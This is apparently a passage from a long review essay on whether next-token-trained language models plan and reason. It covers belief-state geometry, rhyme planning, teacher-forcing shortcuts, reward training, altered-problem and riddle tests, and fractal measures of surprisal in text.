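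Commenters on the result pointed out that the fractal comes from updating beliefs about the source's state. The source has only three states and outputs a simple string of letters, but the beliefs of anyone who tracks it by Bayes' rule will form the fractal. *Simplex Progress Report July 2025* (2025) likewise states that the structure of the token sequences does not directly give the geometry. The finding is therefore not evidence that language itself is self-similar, which is a claim about surprisal in texts.

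Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next letter would contain these probabilities. They recorded the 64 numbers that represent each position in the transformer's final layer, and used linear regression to find the flat, two-dimensional slice that best matched the correct belief states. The fractal appeared in this slice. It emerged gradually during training, and it reappeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

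In Mess3, the next-letter probabilities contain the same information as the belief state, so Mess3 alone can't show whether a transformer represents more than its next-token prediction. The researchers also tested a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. No two tokens in this process are correlated, so a table of token pairs could do no better than guess. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the transformer's internal representations closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The match with belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

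This is good evidence against the simple version of the critic's argument, but it comes from tiny systems with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues tested whether the probabilities that Bayesian updating would produce can be read from the transformer, but not whether the transformer carries out the updating. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that the intermediate fractals in simple transformers are closely related to those of an ideal observer, but not the same.

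Evidence from full-sized language models is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for searching them for such shapes, but warns that a group of components can look like one of these shapes when each component just covers a different part of the same variable's range. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that base models encode their predictions on curved surfaces, but the evidence so far covers only numerical settings.

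### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming couplets can test planning in ordinary language, because the word that completes a couplet comes many tokens after the word it must rhyme with. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as its end. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

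Training on single tokens can produce this because attention heads carry information forward from the line break. When the model predicts the rhyming word badly, training adjusts both the computation at that word and the earlier computation that fed into it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. To steer a model towards a rhyme, they took its average internal activity at the end of lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. After a line ending in "wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight". They also deleted the first line and the final rhyme word from unsteered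 couplets, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model's guesses matched the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that this sort of planning is universal, even in models with only 1 billion weights.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words before it. A model counting by twos (0, 2, 4, 6) doesn't need a plan, even though an observer could predict its later output from its internal state. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes sites in a model where researchers can read off a rhyme from sites where swapping in the state from a different rhyme redirects the output.

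Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models and found the clearest planning over very short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion weights usually wrote "an" when it was needed. That model did worse when the researchers switched off its features for the planned word. On couplets, the larger models often rhymed and identified a rhyme ahead of time, but they seldom planned far ahead.

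The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues mostly steered a model towards a rhyme and observed how the line changed to fit it, whereas Hanna and Ameisen traced what models do without steering. A model may be able to write towards a chosen word but rarely do so on its own. The safest reading is that next-token training produces some planning, over about a line of verse, and that the extent of this planning varies a good deal between models.

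### When good prediction needs no plan

The best case for the careful version of the critic's argument comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They begin by rejecting two familiar arguments. Defenders of next-token prediction note that the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, r₃, …) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂) × …

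A model that got every factor right could therefore imitate any writer, including one who plans, but this doesn't show that training will find such a model. Critics reply that small errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86%. But that argument assumes that the model has learned to predict well, and that nothing checks its output and corrects mistakes.

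Bachmann and Nagarajan's own argument is about learning. They designed a task that is easy to solve, in which several paths lead out from a central node and the model has to find the one that reaches a given goal. Take a small example with two paths:

- 4 → 9 → 2 → 6
- 4 → 1 → 8 → 3

The prompt lists the six links in a scrambled order, then gives the start, 4, and the goal, 3. The correct answer is 4, 1, 8, 3. Someone who works backwards can solve this without searching. The link that ends in 3 begins with 8, the link that ends in 8 begins with 1, and the link that ends in 1 begins with 4.

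During training, however, the model is shown the correct answer up to the token it must predict, a practice called teacher forcing. When it predicts 8, it already has "4, 1", so it only has to find the link that begins with 1 and copy the other end. This takes little more than an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. The same method works for 3. It fails only at the first step, the choice between 9 and 1, which is the only step that requires looking ahead.

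Bachmann and Nagarajan call the trick a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's movements. Once the model has learned the trick, it learns nothing more from predicting the later tokens. It must then learn the backward method entirely from predicting the first step, and a partly correct method barely improves that prediction. If each of five backward steps could be any of ten operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and only the right one reliably improves the prediction.

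The results matched this account. The researchers trained several models, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than picking a path at random, which gives about 50% accuracy with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even if the goal was elsewhere. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) stresses that the failure occurs even on very small graphs.

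This is a problem for the scale argument, in which larger patterns are built from smaller ones. Here, learning a small copying pattern removed the model's training signal for the larger one.

Two changes helped. In one, the researchers asked for the path in reverse, as 3, 8, 1, 4. Each step then became a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. In the other, they hid the correct answer during training by replacing it with a repeated dummy token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually too hard, but it worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the later steps of the path before the earlier ones.

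The model still predicted one token at a time when it succeeded on the reversed version, so next-token prediction caused trouble only when the answer put the hardest decision first and showed no working. A model could avoid this obstacle by writing the path backwards in a reasoning trace before giving the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result is compatible with earlier findings that written steps make some otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable.

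It is also unclear how often ordinary text has this structure. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) presents the same failure as a general pitfall of teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that it might affect stories, since an author often has to plan the backstory that will resolve a conflict before introducing the conflict. A model that learned to write plausible resolutions from the preceding pages might never learn to prepare for them. They call this a conjecture and say it would be hard to test. Models have learned to write rhyming couplets, which also require looking ahead. A likely reason is that the first line already supplies the sound, so finding a candidate word takes about one step instead of a chain of steps.

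Nagarajan and other colleagues extended the argument to open-ended tasks in *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (2025). They built simplified versions of creative work, such as finding unexpected connections between things a model has memorised, and counted the distinct valid answers that were not in the training data. Models that learned to predict several tokens together generally produced more such answers than models that learned one token at a time. These tasks are artificial too, but the results suggest that next-token training may make a model's output less original, as well as causing outright failures.

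A language model can also predict well with an inaccurate model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The transformers nearly always proposed legal turns. But two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same continuations, and the transformers often treated them differently. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the output contained streets that don't exist, and some of the transformers failed badly when forced to take detours.

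A transformer that learned from random routes recovered the city's structure much better than one that learned from efficient routes. Both had the same objective, so the difference came from the data. Efficient routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, and a model can predict them well without learning this. The result is consistent with the theory of Shai and colleagues because that theory describes an ideal predictor, and a model that predicts familiar routes almost perfectly may still be far from ideal on unfamiliar ones.

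### Training by reward

If prediction encourages shortcuts, developers could instead train models to reason from the start by rewarding correct results, as *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper draws an analogy with computer Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved by playing for reward. Its successor AlphaZero skipped the human games and became stronger. Han and colleagues suspect that pretraining on human text likewise gives language models habits that later reward training can't fully undo.

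Han and colleagues tested the idea on a small Go board. A program trained only by reward won every game against one that had only imitated experts. Against programs that imitated experts and then trained by reward, it won 66% or 92% of games, depending on how strongly a penalty kept them close to their earlier play. Much of the disadvantage therefore seems to come from the penalty. Han and colleagues accept that the two approaches could reach the same standard without the penalty and with unlimited training, but they argue that language models need such a penalty because the models may otherwise drift into gibberish that scores well.

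Their experiment with a language model is less direct. They took Qwen 1.5B, which had already had ordinary pretraining, and taught it to recognise perpendicular vectors. Reward training alone raised its accuracy on new problems from 89% to 93%. When they trained it on questions paired with bare answers before the reward training, it reached 100% on the training problems but fell to 80% on new ones. The model had learned to state an answer immediately, so the reward stage had no intermediate steps to improve. This is a good reason to avoid training on bare answers, but it doesn't show that pretraining on text is harmful, since both versions started from the same pretrained model.

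The full experiment is hard to run. A model that starts from random weights writes random tokens, and with a vocabulary of 40,000 there are about 10⁴⁶ possible sequences of just ten tokens, almost none of which would earn a reward. Han and colleagues suggest starting with artificial puzzles that use very few tokens and moving gradually towards language. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, that skills learned on narrow puzzles may not transfer, and that knowledge and reasoning may be too intertwined to learn separately.

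It is also uncertain what reward training adds to a model that can already predict text. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) studied this in noughts and crosses, where a computer can list every position and calculate the best moves. Before training, three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights found a best move in 0.4% to 8% of positions, even when the researchers forced them to use the required answer format. After training, they did so in 27% to 76%.

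The improvement did not fully generalize. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was shown as a grid of characters instead of described in words. Rotating or reflecting a board shouldn't change the strategy, but the models chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time, whether or not they had trained on that family of boards. Nagar and Tan also trained simple classifiers to read information from the best model's internal activity. The classifiers identified whose turn it was perfectly both before and after the reward training. They were less accurate at identifying strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, and reward training did not improve their accuracy. Nagar and Tan conclude that the training made the models rely more on information already explicit in the prompt, without adding new strategic concepts.

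This partly supports both Piper and the reader who disagreed with her. The information the classifiers were built to detect was already in the model before reward training, as the reader would expect. But the models could hardly play until that training taught them to use it, and learning to use it is a real gain in ability. The poor transfer to grids and rotated boards is better evidence of shallow learning than the absence of new concepts. Even that evidence covers only one game and models far smaller than those that solved open mathematical problems in 2026. Nagar and Tan also examined the models' internal states at the last token of the prompt, so they would have missed any reasoning that developed while the models were writing their traces.

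## What mistakes on altered problems show

The models that learned noughts and crosses played worse when the board appeared as a grid of characters, though the game was the same. Researchers have run many similar tests on larger models, changing the names, numbers or wording of a problem to see whether accuracy falls. Critics generalize from the failures, an inference that can be called the argument from error.

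1. An altered problem has the same logic as the original and differs only in surface form.
2. A system that solved the original by following its logic would do just as well on the altered version.
3. The model does worse on the altered version.
4. So the model relied on surface form to solve the original.

Many critics then go further and conclude that the model has no general method for such problems.

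Melanie Mitchell describes an early case in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*. OpenAI's GPT-4 was very good at predicting what short Python programs would print. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, so item 1 of "orange, banana, apple" is "banana". Researchers then told GPT-4 about ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it counts from one. A human programmer could presumably adapt easily, but GPT-4's accuracy was much lower. Its accuracy also fell when the researchers asked whether chess moves were legal in a game where knights and bishops had swapped places. GPT-4 still often did better than chance, though, and the researchers concluded that memorisation and reasoning can coexist in one model.

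A drop in accuracy supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 60 of the altered ones. Its success on at least 30 problems depended on something the alteration removed. But we still need to explain how it solved 60 altered problems, apart from any lucky guesses. The alteration may also have changed more than the surface. If it made a problem longer, more ambiguous or harder to answer, premise 2 is false, because a careful reasoner would do worse too.

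### New numbers and new wording

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues applied the argument to school mathematics with GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test that alters a standard set of word problems. According to the summary in *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025), changing the numbers lowered accuracy, and adding irrelevant details lowered it even more. The models tested are now at least two years old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

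Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, studied three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, all of which had learned partly by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. These models could sometimes solve a school problem without writing any reasoning trace. To test whether the models were just remembering the answers, the researchers took the problems each one could solve this way and changed one number in each problem, intending to make the old answer wrong.

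The models still gave the original answer to 27% to 32% of the edited English problems when scored over ten attempts. The share fell to between 16% and 25% when they could write out their reasoning. These figures probably overstate how often the models recalled the original answer, because it was still correct for about a tenth of the edited problems.

The researchers also reworded the problems without changing their meaning. The models solved at least 99% of the reworded English problems with a trace and 70% to 86% without one. Some of the failures without a trace may be due to chance. Models were tested only on problems they had solved at least once in ten attempts, so a model that had solved a problem by luck might miss it on a second run even with the original wording.

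So these models seem to recalculate most answers, at least on easy problems. The rewording test is better evidence for this than the number test, which counts only repeats of the old answer, so a model that gave a new wrong answer would pass it.

The language of the problem mattered too. Even with a trace, the smallest model solved only 35% of the reworded problems in Swahili, compared with 100% in English. It may have misread the Swahili, in which case its arithmetic could be as good as in English, so the argument from error is not enough to show that it relied on surface form.

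### Longer puzzles

Researchers can also make a problem longer instead of disguising it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with four puzzles, the best known of which is the Tower of Hanoi. Disks are stacked in order of size on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same simple procedure works for any number of disks.

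Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, and on the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although most were well below the output limit. Putting the correct procedure in the prompt didn't help.

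Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost perfectly solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of this puzzle with many pairs. If so, the models' success depended on how familiar a puzzle was, as the argument from error predicts.

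Commentators immediately disagreed about the result. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* presented it as further evidence that even reasoning models fail outside their training distribution. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the test was closer to a trick question, made so hard that the models ran out of output tokens.

Lawsen (2025) made the most detailed objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that the AI model Claude Opus largely wrote. One objection was that the larger puzzles need more output than models can produce. At about 10 tokens a move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had available. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the sizes above 12. But the limit would not explain failures at eight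 disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen answers that models sometimes stop before they reach the limit, and he cites one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

That doesn't explain most of the failures. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of it took turns, they did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

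Lawsen also correctly pointed out that the original test included unsolvable river crossings, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and that models were marked wrong for failing them. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too, but noted that the models were already failing with three pairs.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it for 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution is long but simple, because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 trips. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. So the number of moves is a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

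Lawsen also suggested that the models might simply be slipping, since small errors accumulate over a long output. Shojaee and colleagues replied that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always chose the most likely token. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but a model can make mistakes without it. A person who knew the procedure would probably also make a mistake if they had to write out all 255 moves without touching a disk.

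Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, to test whether they could describe the procedure apart from whether they could carry it out. He reports very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The puzzle is also a standard programming exercise, so a model could have memorized the program.

The puzzles show that reasoning models of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long procedures in text. It's less clear whether surface form was the cause. A longer puzzle is harder for anyone who has to keep track of the disks, and the idea that river crossings are rarer online is a guess about training data.

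The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that researchers at Arizona State University trained a model from scratch, so they didn't have to guess what was in its training data. The tasks were simple operations on letters. One shifts each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, so that a shift of 13 turns A into N. Another rotates the letters within a word, so that APPLE becomes EAPPL. The researchers trained the model on some rules and word lengths and tested it on others. For example, they trained it on four-letter words and tested it on words of three or five letters.

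Accuracy fell quickly. The model's reasoning traces imitated those from its training, and it added or dropped letters to match the length it was trained on. Inserting a few meaningless tokens before the word also disrupted it. The researchers called such reasoning a "brittle mirage".

This is good evidence that the model relied on surface form, because the researchers knew exactly what it had learned from, but it is much weaker evidence about commercial models. A model trained only on four-letter words is unlikely to learn a rule for words of any length, whereas a training set of trillions of words contains the same operations in many forms. A small test by The Decoder is consistent with this. The researchers had given an example in which a Google model said that 1776 was a leap year and then that it was a normal year. GPT-5 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered the question correctly.

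### When the usual answer is wrong

One way to test whether a model has memorised the answer to a question is to remove that answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues took multiple-choice exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. They gave 16 models 13,346 of these questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects. In English, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for OpenAI's o3-mini, from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 66% to 9% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

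Models lost an average of 50% of their accuracy on questions the researchers had never published, compared with 57% on MMLU. This difference fits the idea that some of MMLU's public answers were in the training data.

Altering the question changes more than its familiarity, however. A model can answer the original by recognising the right option, but to answer the altered version it has to reject all the others. Someone who judges each wrong option correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will reject all three only about 73% of the time.

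Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 9% also needs explaining. The researchers suggest that models have learned that "none of the others" is rarely the right choice. This is an exam habit that relies on surface form, but a model could have it whether or not it understood the subject.

In their follow-up, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) report that performance on altered problems dropped substantially less for recent models trained for reasoning, and that a model's size did not reliably predict how much its performance dropped.

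Cheap models still have the problem, at least when they do little reasoning. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages in which an American court cites an earlier case, and asked which of several statements described what that case had decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, so that the right answer was "none". Six language models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of these questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate and the much older GPT-4o-mini the highest. Demir ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may not apply to stronger models or to the same models at higher settings.

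The language models may fail partly because they are not cautious enough. Demir also tested Jev, a model that gives each option a probability instead of writing text. When no statement was correct, Jev chose one anyway only 30% of the time. But it answered "none" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct statement, while each of the six language models did so in less than 8%. A model can therefore do better on this test without knowing more about the law, just by answering "none" more readily.

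Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested memory against reasoning more directly in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

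Nine models were each given every riddle ten times, and 100 adults answered six riddles each. Any logically valid solution counted as correct.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

More than 90% of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. To find out whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an unaltered riddle's words and asked it to continue. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to solve the altered version.

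This is probably the best evidence for the argument from error. The altered riddles are no longer than the originals and usually need less thought, so extra difficulty can't easily explain the drop in accuracy. Only memory of the original explains why models do worse on an easier version of a riddle they know well.

The test has limits, though. None of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well even under these conditions, although it had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, so memorising a riddle doesn't make the mistake inevitable. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. The study therefore can't show how people who have memorised the original respond to an altered version.

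### Whether people make the same mistakes

People often use the argument from error to contrast models with humans. This contrast relies on an unstated assumption that someone who really reasons isn't misled by irrelevant details. Studdiford and Lupyan tested that assumption by giving 142 people and 46 models the same questions about everyday situations. In one question, soup is on a table and Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another, a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, and the respondent has to say whether the painting is now north or south of him.

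People got only 71% right, and their accuracy depended on details that shouldn't matter. They did better when the thing to the north was a city instead of a painting. In questions where Ali turned on the stove, 79% correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew.

The models tended to make mistakes on the same kinds of question as people. Studdiford and Lupyan divided the questions into 22 groups by topic and format. Across these groups, people's accuracy was most similar to that of Google's Gemma 4 12B, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Both also tended to get the same individual questions wrong, though the match was looser. This looser match remained after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were and how low a probability GPT-2 assigned to the text.

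The people's mistakes were not just carelessness. A second group was later shown the questions they had got wrong again, and a mistake the first time raised the odds of another almost fourfold. Participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. They don't seem to have been secretly using chatbots either. The researchers collected the main data in January 2025, before AI agents made online studies less reliable, and found no separate cluster of suspiciously model-like participants.

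Some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable interpretations. People who mention that Ali turned on the stove usually mean that it heated the stew, whatever they said about the table. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity, which is why they asked for the more likely answer. But if we excuse people for this reason, we have to excuse models too. Perhaps we should also excuse models for expecting a trick in a question that looks like a riddle.

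Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads to find out what made the models' answers human-like. They made two altered versions of each question, one with a change of structure that alters the correct answer, such as "north" to "south", and one with a change of content that doesn't, such as "painting" to "mountain". They then ran a model on the original question, but replaced one head's output with its output for an altered version, and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers shifted. Some heads mattered more when the content changed, and others when the structure changed.

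Finally, they switched heads off. In Gemma 4 12B, switching off even a few of the content-sensitive heads made its answers less like people's, while switching off the heads that responded to structure had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern also held across the 15 models whose heads they analysed. In Gemma, switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more, though the evidence for this was weaker, so these heads seem to contribute to right answers as well as wrong ones.

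Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The ablations support this for the models, but the evidence for people is indirect, because researchers can't switch off parts of a participant's brain in the same way, and similar errors can have different causes. Language models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the results of human habits without the mental process behind them.

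The strongest models were also the least human-like on this task. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, well above the human participants, because they avoided many of the common mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models still match patterns but have learned abstractions better suited to the task. They couldn't inspect the models' internal workings, so this remains a guess.

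The hidden premise that a system misled by irrelevant content doesn't reason is therefore false in general, because it would mean that people don't reason either. Critics can still defend a weaker version. Mitchell points out that people can, at least sometimes, reason without regard to content if they have enough time and a good reason to. Studdiford and Lupyan agree that people can step back and see that they have made a mistake. The comparison should then be between people and models that both have time to think, but the riddle experiment didn't give the models that time.

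### Why a failure doesn't prove that a method is missing

The riddles show that several leading models of early 2026 sometimes rely on surface form, even when a literal answer is easy. They would show that a model has no general method only if a model with such a method would always use it, which is doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the altered riddles, though it could presumably work out which day follows Sunday. The remembered answer probably interfered with the literal one and often displaced it. Similarly, the people who thought the stew would get warmer presumably knew that a stove doesn't heat a pot on a table.

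Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. But a defender who blames every failure on performance makes the claim of competence impossible to test, and so does a sceptic who counts every success as interpolation. Success also doesn't prove that a method is abstract, because, as Studdiford and Lupyan note, content-sensitive parts could in principle produce behaviour that looks perfectly general.

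Researchers learn more by removing the possible obstacles one at a time. If a model fails without writing a reasoning trace, they can let it write one. When Liu and colleagues did this, nearly all the failures on reworded English problems disappeared, so those failures were not evidence of a missing method. If an answer is too long, researchers can ask for it in parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed on the Tower of Hanoi when asked this way, and other models failed even when given the procedure. These failures are better evidence that the models lacked something, though it may have been the ability to carry out a long procedure without slips rather than the procedure itself.

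The next step is to run the same 30 riddle pairs with extended reasoning switched on. If the models then stopped looking for tricks, the original mistakes would resemble a person's hasty first answer. If they still looked for tricks after working through the literal reading, that would greatly strengthen the case that they can't set a familiar pattern aside.

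## Whether language has a self-similar structure

The scale argument starts from the claim that patterns in language repeat from small scales to large ones. The claim sounds plausible because clauses sit inside clauses and a chapter's argument can follow the same order as a single sentence, but such resemblances are easy to find and hard to test. The main evidence for the claim is now a measurement by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues.

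### From coastlines to surprisal

The usual example of self-similarity is a coastline. A map of Britain shows bays and headlands, and a closer map of one bay shows smaller bays and headlands. Without a scale bar, it would be hard to tell which map covers more ground. The small bays resemble the large ones only statistically, in how often and how sharply the coastline bends.

A coastline has no definite length, because a shorter ruler follows more of the bends. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot estimated the fractal dimension of Britain's coast at 1.25, which means that the number of ruler-lengths it takes to go round varies with the length of the ruler, τ, as follows:

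N(τ) ∝ τ^(−1.25)

Halving the ruler multiplies the number of steps by 2^1.25, or about 2.4, instead of 2. The measured length therefore grows by about 19%, whether the ruler started at 100 kilometres or at one. This is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Power laws have the same form at every scale, so researchers look for them to test for self-similarity.

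To apply this to text, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues first turned documents into lines. They used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to compute the surprisal of each token given all the tokens before it. They rescaled the surprisals to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added them up token by token. The running total rises through surprising passages and falls through predictable ones. This produces a jagged line, which mathematicians call a random walk, that looks like a chart of share prices.

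Suppose four tokens have surprisals of 1, 1, 5 and 5 bits. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the rescaled values are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the running totals are −1, −2, −1 and 0. If the same surprisals came in the order 1, 5, 1, 5, the running totals would be −1, 0, −1 and 0. The average surprisal is the same in both orders, but the running total moves further from zero in the first because similar surprisals are grouped together.

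The documents came from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, court opinions, research papers, code and other text. The researchers used only documents longer than 4,000 tokens and analyzed only about the first 2,000 tokens (roughly eight pages) of each.

### Two exponents

The self-similarity exponent, S, describes how the line's shape changes with scale. A walk is self-similar if stretching it τ times in length has the same statistical effect as stretching it τ^S times in height. To estimate S, the researchers took pairs of points τ tokens apart and counted how often the line was at almost the same height at both. This probability followed a power law:

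p(τ) ∝ τ^(−S)

The median S was 0.59, so making the gap ten times longer reduces the probability to about 26% of what it was. A walk that goes up or down by the toss of a coin is also self-similar, with an S of 0.5 and a reduction to about 32%. The evidence for self-similarity is therefore that a single power law fits both short and long gaps, and the particular value of S matters less.

A walk made from coin tosses is also self-similar, but nobody can predict coin tosses, so self-similarity alone gives a model nothing to learn. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues make this point, and for this reason they also measured the Hurst exponent, H, which shows whether the steps of the walk depend on one another. For the first n tokens, one subtracts the average step from each step, takes the distance between the resulting line's highest and lowest points, and divides it by the standard deviation of the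 steps. This quantity, the rescaled range, is 2 for the first order in the four-token example and 1 for the second. It grows as n^H. H is 0.5 if the steps are independent and higher if surprising stretches tend to persist. The median for the Pile was 0.70.

Fractional Brownian motion, the textbook model of a walk with memory, shows most simply what this would mean. In this model, the variance of the running total after n tokens, which is the square of its typical distance from the average, grows as n^(2H). Going from 200 tokens to 2,000 multiplies the variance by 10 if H is 0.5, and by 10^1.4, or about 25, if H is 0.7. The variance grows faster at 0.7 because long surprising stretches push the total far from the average before predictable ones bring it back.

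In the same model, the correlation between steps n tokens apart falls as n^(2H − 2), which is n^(−0.6) when H is 0.7. At ten times the distance, about a quarter of the correlation remains. The sum of these correlations over all distances grows without limit, which is the definition of long-range dependence. If the correlation instead halved with each extra token, the sum would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 1.

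S and H can differ, although they are equal in fractional Brownian motion and people often treat them as the same. For example, they differ in a walk whose steps are independent and mostly tiny, with an occasional enormous one. The enormous steps carry the walk away from its starting point faster than coin tosses would, so S is above 0.5. But no step helps to predict the next, so H is still 0.5.

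The textbook model doesn't fit language very well either. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues directly measured how the spread of the walk grows with the gap, using a third exponent, J (the Joseph exponent). If surprisal followed fractional Brownian motion with H at 0.7, J would also be 0.7, but its median was 0.49. In the real documents, ten times more text multiplied the variance by about 10, as it would for coin tosses, rather than the 25 the model predicts. Rescaled-range estimates tend to be too high for short series, which may explain part of the difference between H and J.

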